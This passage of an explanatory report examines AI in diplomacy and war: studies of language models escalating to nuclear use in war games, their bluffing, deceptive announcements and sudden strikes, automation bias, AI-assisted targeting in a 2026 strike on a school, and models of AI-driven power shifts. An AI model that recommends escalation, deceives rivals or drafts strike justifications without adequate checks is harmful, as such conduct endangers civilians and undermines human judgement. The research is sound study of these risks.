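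CSIS warns that without precise prompting, a model's drafts may drift towards compromises that suit neither Ukraine nor the United States. That is a fault in a tool for Ukraine's negotiators, but a mediator might want a draft that starts from the middle. Where the middle falls still depends on the documents in the collection. If most of the articles come from one side's press, the model may treat that side's position as the normal one.

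Mediators also have to explain why a proposal is fair, and saying that a model suggested it doesn't do that. Benjamin Jensen, who works on the CSIS tools, told WBGO (2025), an American public radio station, that it is very difficult to know why a model produces a particular result. A mediator who gets an idea from AI should therefore be able to defend it without mentioning AI. If no one on the team can justify a clause in terms both sides would understand, it should be left out of the draft.

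Confidentiality is a harder problem. Suppose a rebel leader privately tells the mediator that the rebels would settle for two cabinet seats instead of five. If the mediator enters this into a commercial chatbot and it leaks, the government will offer two, and the leader's own fighters may call the concession treason. Even without a hacker, if one system holds both sides' secrets and helps draft an offer for the government, the offer's wording could reveal that two seats would be enough.

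A mediator can reduce this risk by keeping each party's files in a separate system and the most dangerous facts only on paper. Ma and colleagues suggest running models on an organisation's own computers, so that nothing goes to an outside company. A stolen laptop could still expose the files, and a small team may not have anyone who can keep the system secure. The parties also need to know what the mediator does with their words. Misrepresentation was one of the main worries at the CSIS workshop, and a summary that turns "we could discuss this" into "we agree" might damage trust even if someone corrects it the next day.

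Access to AI tools is unequal. A foreign ministry can have a secure system, its own archives and dozens of analysts to check the output, while a village delegation may have one shared phone and speak a language that the model handles badly. AI could narrow this gap, because a delegation that can't afford a lawyer can at least ask the model what a clause means. It could also widen the gap if the ministry uses its system to predict how little the villagers would accept.

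A mediator could offer every party the same AI tool, with training and an interpreter, and let each keep its own files. Some parties will refuse because they don't trust the mediator enough to type their plans into its software. The mediator could then pay for each of them to have an independent adviser of its choice, and allow enough time between drafts for people without AI to read them.

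## Do AI advisers make escalation more likely?

A government in a crisis can also ask an AI system whether to threaten, attack or back down. Escalation means a step to a more forceful level of threat or violence. AI advice makes it more likely if the model recommends more force than the leader had in mind and the leader follows the recommendation. Most researchers have tested how a model acts when it plays the leader, which is easier to measure. But a model that fights hard in a game may still advise a president to wait, and the president may ignore it, so researchers also need evidence of what models advise and whether leaders follow that advice.

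### How a language-model war game works

In a war game, people play governments or commanders in an imagined crisis. When language models replace the people, a program sends each model a description of its country, the crisis and the rules. The model writes its reasoning and picks a move, usually from a list. The program works out what happens, updates the description and sends it back for the next turn. Each move has a score for how forceful it is, so researchers can track escalation across turns.

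In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models. In each run, one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 moves that ranged from negotiations to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the design, reports that all five models were prone to sudden escalation. The model that escalated most was the only one whose developer had not trained it on people's ratings of its answers, which suggests that such training adds some restraint.

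*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The pattern may be older than language models. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study in which heavily automated war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

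### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the game that drew the most alarming headlines. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One side had more warheads and the other had a much larger army. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total.

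On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intention publicly and chose an action privately, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital. The models received descriptions of the actions but no scores.

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. In 76 per cent of games, a model threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys cities.

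| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was close to losing. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Payne scores that as zero, neither escalation nor concession. A mediator would probably call it de-escalation if troops had already crossed a border, so the finding of "no concessions" partly reflects where Payne set the zero point.

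Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else in the study. In the nine games with no time limit except a maximum of 40 turns, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time. The other twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory won, and GPT-5.2 reached that level in every one it played. In one of them it had shown restraint for 18 turns, often threatening more than it carried out. Gemini interpreted this as a habit of bluffing and predicted a conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this change in behaviour.

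Claude, by contrast, bluffed by understating what it would do. At low levels of force, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, where nuclear weapons came in, it did more than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Of 285 explicit threats in these games of the form "if you do this, we will do that", only 77 led the rival to de-escalate on the next turn.

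### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead ended the game at once. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but deaths were not part of the victory conditions. A threat to destroy cities had its full value only after one side had already used a nuclear weapon. The models couldn't see the scores, but they could see territory change hands after each turn.

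Under these rules, a losing side facing a deadline has almost no reason for restraint. It is certain to lose if it holds back on the last turn, so a strike can't make its result worse. A real government that loses a disputed province still has its cities, and a nuclear strike would put them at risk.

The instructions also favored escalation. In the scenario about fear of a first strike, Payne told the models that survival required "decisive nuclear action". In that scenario, Gemini made the study's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. In another, Payne told the models that the taboo on nuclear weapons exists for good reason, but that a state facing annihilation must consider every option. Both scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

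The other two all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents built into the game. Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear level, even just a warning, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with something one to three steps more forceful. At 10 per cent, a model that takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on population centres. An order to move nuclear weapons closer to the front could also become a nuclear strike by accident.

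Accidents are a real danger in a nuclear crisis, and Payne included them to see how models would handle one. But the simulated accidents only made actions more escalatory. Real orders can also fail in ways that reduce escalation, such as when a missile doesn't launch or an officer refuses to fire it. A fairer simulation would include both kinds of failure and report the models' choices separately from the outcomes.

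The 95 per cent figure may overstate nuclear use, because it seems to include any action ranked at or above a tactical strike, and two of the higher-ranking actions are threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a side threatened cities without the full effects of nuclear war. Even if no weapon went off in three of the 20 games counted, that would leave 17 of 21, or 81 per cent. The models plainly used nuclear weapons readily in this game, but it is harder to tell how much of that was due to the game itself.

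### Does escalation come from the models or the games?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a small experiment suggesting that escalation comes from how the game is set up. The researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players act as Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players could write any move and set their own goals. In the first version, the players tested some nuclear weapons as a show of force but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the tests. Finally, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear weapons.

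League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say that this can't settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since the players had no assigned goals in the first two versions and no menu of moves in any of them. Comparing the versions within their experiment is more informative, because the nuclear strikes came just after the players received the new goal.

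*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation, attributing the problem to the texts that models learn from. Famous books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war after it has begun. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, for the sake of deterrence, while records of the private meetings where officials express doubts rarely become training data.

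The two explanations are compatible. A model could have learned mostly coercive ways to win a crisis and still use them only when someone tells it to win. League and Dawson propose an inexpensive test with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario. Some players would choose moves from a menu and others would write their own. Within each group, half would get a goal and half would set their own. Escalation should be common in all four groups if the training texts are the main cause, but only in the two groups with assigned goals if those goals are the main cause.

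Repeating a game many times doesn't remove a bias that the model has in every run. League and Dawson saw this in a set of Napoleonic war games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, because the model was reproducing history.

Panda and Reddie also object that games between models show how models behave, while people still run real wars. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do, but it matters less for judging AI advisers, because a government needs to know how the model behaves. League and Dawson expect future decision-makers to be teams of people and AI, and want to use war games to study both.

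### What models recommend when someone asks

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to how an official might use a model. Experts wrote its 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each escalation scenario, a model had to recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The researchers placed different countries in each scenario, sometimes added sentences about the danger, and asked each question five times with the options in random order. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers in total.

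The models recommended a nuclear option in some of their answers on escalation, from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of these were threats to use nuclear weapons. Each model recommended actually using them in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. The threats still matter because a leader who makes one then has to carry it out or back down in public.

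The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who put the same question to the same system could therefore get very different advice. Asking several times would easily reveal the problem, but it wouldn't make the advice good. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use the most.

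When the models advised North Korea, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The country mattered more than the added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, which raised the rate by 8 percentage points at most. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But if a model carries the same tendency into predictions, an analyst who asks what North Korea will do next might get an exaggerated answer, and that could frighten a government into acting first.

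These figures can't show whether AI would make escalation more likely, because nobody gave the same scenarios to people. Even ERNIE would be more aggressive than experienced officials if they chose a nuclear threat 5 per cent of the time, but all eight models would be more restrained on average if officials chose it 30 per cent of the time. The format also left out much of what diplomats do, such as sending a private message, consulting an ally or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all subjects, most of the models' alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them.

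### The same crisis in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a question changes the advice AI models give. The models advised a state in the last round of a board game about a scarce resource. Only their side had nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and the other side couldn't retaliate. The instructions said the leadership expected to win, and they never mentioned civilians or ethics.

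When the state was already far ahead and would have won anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1's rate in the same scenario was 53 per cent in English and 13 per cent in Japanese. When neither side was ahead, Sonnet's rate was 93 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When a launch was the only way to win, Sonnet's rates were similar, at 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs in both languages.

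To find the cause, Touchent kept the question in English and told Sonnet to reason in Japanese. The launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent. It was 80 per cent when the question was in Japanese and the reasoning in English. The language of the reasoning therefore matters more than the language of the question. In Japanese, Sonnet often wrote about moral duty and the loss of millions of lives, although the instructions mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects more of the memory of their victims, which is plausible but hard to test without the training data.

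An instruction unrelated to war had an effect that deserves more attention than the Japanese result. Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs in the main test, but in 93 per cent after Touchent added a sentence telling it to write all its analysis in English. Other languages aren't reliably safer, since French and Portuguese raised Gemini Pro's rate from 53 to 100 per cent. Each version had only 30 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

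GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so it shows how much the set-up matters.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state that wins or loses everything on a fixed turn | 100% of games |
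| Touchent | Advise a state that can launch without retaliation | 93–100% of answers |

Each game contains many decisions, so the rate per game will be higher than the rate per answer, and Payne's figures may include some threats. Even so, differences this large make it hard to call GPT-5.2 simply peaceful or aggressive. Its advice depended on what counted as winning, much as League and Dawson suspected. A government that wants to know how its own system would behave has to test it with the instructions, documents and deadlines its staff would use.

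### Asking for restraint

Prompting might also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter reran the eight-country game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Before each move, they had it write a private note of up to 250 words on ways to de-escalate. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions fell from about six across ten games to none. A note on balancing goals against risks lowered the score by 28 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8 per cent, so having the model write about de-escalation worked much better than giving it facts.

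Elbaum and Panter also lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Setting it close to zero reduced the escalation score by 48 per cent. Any user with access to these settings can make such changes for free. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

One small model in one game is not enough evidence for that. Tension still rose over the 14 days in every version. The same openness to instructions would let an angry minister get a plan to win by asking for one. The score measures only how little force a country uses, not whether it reaches its goals. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and lost every time to other models, because they learned that they could pressure it. A good adviser has to recognise when restraint will calm a rival and when it will invite an attack,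 and none of these scores measures that ability.

### Whether people follow the advice

The effect of an adviser on escalation depends on which advice the leader accepts. In simple form, it is

*u* × *f* − *d* × *g*

where *u* is the share of decisions in which the model recommends more force than the leader intended, and *f* is how often the leader then follows it. *d* and *g* are the same for advice to use less force. Suppose a model urges more force in 10 per cent of decisions and less in 20 per cent, so that it is mostly a voice for caution. If the leader accepts half of the forceful advice and a tenth of the cautious advice, the result is 5 per cent minus 2 per cent. Escalation becomes 3 percentage points more common, even though the model was more cautious than the leader on average.

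People may rely on a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject its advice even when it is good, which they call algorithm aversion. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. Their cases include incidents in army and navy air defence. Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

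*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both errors in a military task. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education and had done the same task in 2022.

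The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. Neither the testing nor the type of adviser had much effect on the public. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the AI more appropriately than the public did, and suggest that the cadets' training may be the reason.

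The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, before receiving any advice, they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the public were right 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance. People who already have the right answer have less reason to change it, so part of the difference may come from skill or effort rather than from what the cadets had learned about AI. The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in that time, which further weakens the comparison. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today, though it shows what is possible.

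*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier paper on the full public survey of 9,000 adults, found that over-reliance was worst among people who knew a little about AI. Many ministers could be in that group. A short briefing on AI might even increase their over-reliance if it makes them more confident without teaching them how the system fails.

Leaders discussing a crisis together may behave differently from people given seven seconds to identify an aircraft. In crisis exercises that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes, participants wanted to know why an AI system recommended something before they would trust it, and they weighed its advice against that of the human experts in the room. AI might even slow decisions, because leaders would also have to work out how it was influencing the other side. *Algorithms and Influence* also found, in two survey experiments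 with American national security experts, that AI use by friendly and rival forces affects decisions in a crisis.

These results suggest that the danger is greatest where people have little time and can't check the answer, as in air defence or missile warning. A cabinet that debates for two days is more likely to notice bad advice. The research still lacks an experiment that follows advice through to a decision. Teams of officials could play the same crisis, write down their intended move, and then be randomly assigned to receive advice from an AI system, a human expert or nobody. Comparing their intended and final moves would show how often each kind of advice led to more or less force.

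### Who has promised to keep people in control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons.

These promises cover only the decision itself. A government can keep its promise and still use AI to judge whether a radar signal is a missile, predict the enemy's next step and rank the possible responses. Rules for conventional weapons can have a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or gives commanders a ranked list of options, even though commanders may have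 no time to check the output independently. A president with six minutes to choose from a model's three options would still be making the decision, as promised, but the model would already have ruled out all the others.

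## How could AI concentrate military power, and why would that be dangerous?

AI could change how much force a government can threaten with, as well as the advice its leaders get. If the change strongly favours one state, that state could gain a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that it could defeat or disarm any rival at a cost it would accept. Other states would then have no way to check what it did. (A few people inside a state could also use AI to escape control, which is a danger to democracy more than to other countries.)

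### Four ways to pull ahead

In a planned air campaign, staff have to find each target, identify it, check that the law allows an attack and match it with a weapon. When this takes hours, the number of staff can limit the pace of an attack as much as the number of aircraft does. Cutting the work from four hours to ten minutes per target would let the same people prepare 24 times as many targets, but a smaller share of those targets might be good ones.

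Cyber operations could give a state a different kind of lead. An AI system that finds software flaws faster than an enemy can repair them might expose that enemy's radar or fuel supply to attack. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers cyber operations the most plausible area for AI to far outperform people. Weisiger also points out that AI can't reliably get into a computer with no network connection, and that Russia's cyberattacks never disabled Ukrainian society, although Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities. Defenders can also use the same tools to find and fix their own flaws first.

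AI may also help find forces that depend on hiding. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and Pruet and colleagues describe long-running efforts to use AI to separate that faint signal from noise. AI might also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make much more sensitive detectors practical at sea. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines on patrol and a rival has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one. The chance of locating all ten is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰), so an attacker would probably miss at least one. If the chance of locating each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance of locating all ten rises to about 90 per cent, so a modest improvement in an already good sensor could remove most of the submarines' protection.

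Faster weapons research would contribute to the other three. A laboratory still has to build and test a new sensor, and a navy has to buy and install it, so AI may speed up design more than delivery. But Pruet and colleagues note that models have tended to improve at many things at once, such as mathematics, coding and writing. If that continues, the first state to reach one important capability will probably be the first to reach several, and its rivals would have to catch up in all of them.

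### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan their strikes. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces the system to 2017, when the Pentagon and Google began using neural networks to recognise targets in battlefield data. Palantir later took over the project.

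Maven now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. It classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles plans for strikes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's frontier language model, ranked the air campaign's targets by importance inside Maven and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Aid agencies use other models for similar office work.

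The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Manson and Chang's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* puts the total at 13,000 by 6 April. These totals don't show how much of the pace came from AI, because it also depended on aircraft, missiles and earlier planning. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) has better evidence from people involved in a Pentagon inquiry, who say that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes.

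### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that at least 123 children died.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility in 2026. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended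 target for the first day.

An outdated record could have led to the same strike without AI. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says no available reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. But the officials in the inquiry also blame heavy reliance on AI and the rush to prepare an overwhelming first attack. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

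Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The software may well have worked as Palantir intended while users relied on it for a check it did not perform. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added a function that checks for reasons to disqualify a target, and this function has already caught some anomalies.

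The military had also cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and the one at Central Command had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school. If a review takes an hour, ten people can check 1,000 targets in about 13 eight-hour days, while one person needs 125. Maven had sped up the preparation of targets, but reviews were no faster. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, says that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them.

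Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company didn't know what role Claude had played, if any, which shows that a supplier may be unable to find out what its model did in a war. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing" but said that it had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Human control offers limited protection when the person deciding has the same wrong record as the machine and little time to question it.

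The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, linked the destruction to an American attack when he spoke to Congress. Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. That month, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the findings.

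According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 27 November. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but this would have little effect if the report can stay "all but complete" indefinitely.

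### Why a sudden shift can start a war

When one state is pulling ahead, its rival may decide to fight before the gap widens, even if the first state has no plan to attack anyone. This is called preventive war. Extending the earlier bargaining example over many periods, such as years, can show why it happens.

A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 per period. A benefit that arrives one period later counts for 0.9 as much, so receiving 1 every period forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. A war decides who gets the territory for good and lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. A now has a 0.6 chance of winning, but a new AI system will raise it to 0.9 next period. A makes the offers, and B can accept or fight.

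If B fights now, it can expect

(0.4 − 0.1) × 10 = 3

If it waits, its chance of winning drops to 0.1 and fighting becomes worth (0.1 − 0.1) × 10 = 0. A can then offer B nothing, and B gains nothing by refusing. The most A can do to keep the peace is to give B the whole yield of the territory in the current period, so waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

B fights because fighting is worth 3 to it and not fighting is worth only 1. War also leaves A worse off, since A gets 5 from it but would keep 7 if it could give B 0.3 in every period and B believed this would continue. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to keep giving B this share, and no one can force it to. Even if A's current leaders are sincere, B also has to worry about their successors.

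B may prefer war even if it isn't certain that the new system will work. Suppose the system might raise A's odds to 0.9, and that otherwise they stay at 0.6 permanently. With these figures, B prefers war if it thinks the system has more than about a 26 per cent chance of working. Exaggerated claims about a coming breakthrough could therefore be dangerous even if the breakthrough never arrives.

The speed of the shift matters more than its final size. If A's chance of winning rises by only 0.05 per period, A can keep the peace by giving B more at the start, while B is still fairly strong.

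| Period | A's chance of winning | What war is worth to B | What A must give B in this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 7 onwards | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Each payment is less than 1, so A can afford it, and together they are worth exactly the 3 that B could expect from fighting in the first period. A ends up just as dominant as before, but without a war. From the starting position, B would tolerate a jump of at most about 0.08 in a single period. This fits Pruet and colleagues' view that abrupt advances in AI are more dangerous than gradual ones. Progress could be gradual in most fields but sudden in one, such as cyber operations.

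B might also attack the AI programme instead of the territory. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could tempt a state into a disarming strike. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", a standoff in which each side can sabotage the other's attempt to dominate. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) doubts that a state could easily deter a rival from developing such a system, because nobody knows what it would look like or which signs would show that a rival was close. A state that can't identify the threshold might strike too early or make threats that its rival doesn't understand. Lonergan still thinks a credible threat to data centres, their power supply or their access to chips might influence a rival.

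### Why a lead might not be decisive

B fights in the example only because its losses from war are small. If B lost 0.3 or more per period instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth at most 1, and A could keep the peace even with the sudden jump. Nuclear weapons raise the losses far beyond that. Weisiger argues that rational leaders would almost never attempt a disarming strike while nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single surviving one could do intolerable damage.

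That argument is strong today, but it assumes that the weapons stay hidden, which better submarine detection would threaten. AI can also help conceal them. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective, acting as a "fog of war machine". An attacker would have to trust its sensors completely, so a defender with good decoys needs to create only a little doubt.

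Superior intelligence has limits against opponents who adapt. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which relied on deception. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. An AI planner might have found the same plan, but it would still have been risky. On the ground, soldiers disperse, hide and give up territory to gain time. In Ukraine, both armies have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. Any weapon that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target, so the army using it has to replace it constantly, and factories may then limit that army more than software does.

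The war on Iran is the best recent evidence for the opposing case. The day after the opening attack, an undetected drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers trying to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, O'Connor reports. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, but his son took over. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI.

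Iran has no nuclear weapons and far weaker forces than the United States, so the war was a fairly easy test of the idea that AI-assisted speed brings victory. American forces had also failed to impose the governments they wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan, despite overwhelming firepower. One war can't show what a much more capable AI would achieve, but in this one, more targets per day did not solve the political problem. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

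Feldstein's point also weakens the reassuring conclusion. A lead that can't deliver victory can still start a war if leaders believe that it will.

Rivals also copy one another. Mishra and colleagues describe smaller states licensing commercial models that they could never afford to build, and Chinese researchers using a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with the security services, which may help the armed forces get new models quickly. Copying makes permanent dominance less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the period before rivals catch up safer. Suppose country A has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now but expects its rival B to reduce that to 0.6 in the next period. Fighting now is worth 8 to A, while waiting is worth at most 7.3 (1 now plus 0.9 × 7 later). A country with a short-lived lead can therefore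 be tempted to attack before it loses that lead.

Slow adoption is another reason for doubt. Lonergan cites research by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armed forces most with organisation, planning and logistics, and not to replace human judgement in battle. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that officials had the information about AI but not enough direct experience to act on it, which the expert called a "visceral belief gap". But the Pentagon made Maven a central part of its operations within about a year, which suggests that armies don't always move slowly. In Minab, the use of safeguards lagged behind the use of AI, which is worse than adopting both slowly.

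### How large is the gap?

The number of advanced chips a country has limits how many AI systems it can train and run. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States had more than five million chips dedicated to AI by early 2026. In a day, these chips could produce several times the text of all the books ever written. Only a few countries make frontier models, although many groups are close behind. Export controls on advanced chips and the cost of building a model keep most smaller states from making their own.

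In 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development, more than seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD combined. Those members are mostly friendly to the United States, and neither China nor Russia is among them, so the comparison is of little use for judging the gap between the United States and its main rivals.

Even a reliable count of each side's chips wouldn't measure military power directly, because most chips serve ordinary customers. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how much useful output a country's chips can produce and how long the government would need to redirect them in an emergency. Suppose one country has ten million chips and can move 4 per cent of them to military work within a month, while its rival has one million and can move 60 per cent. After a month, the rival would have 600,000 chips available for military work and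 the first country would have 400,000.

The value of a larger stock of computing power also depends on how much the important military uses need. If a system that greatly speeds up weapons science needs far more than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could build it, and other countries might fall permanently behind. If it needs little, small groups could develop dangerous weapons too. That would make power less concentrated, but not necessarily make the world safer.

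Rivals can roughly estimate how fast a country's chip supply is growing, which gives them some warning of a shift in power, but they can't see what its models discover. A breakthrough in a small data centre may go unnoticed, so a rival has to guess how close one is. In the preventive-war example, a guess above 26 per cent was enough for the rival to start a war.

### Would a lead held by democracies keep the peace?

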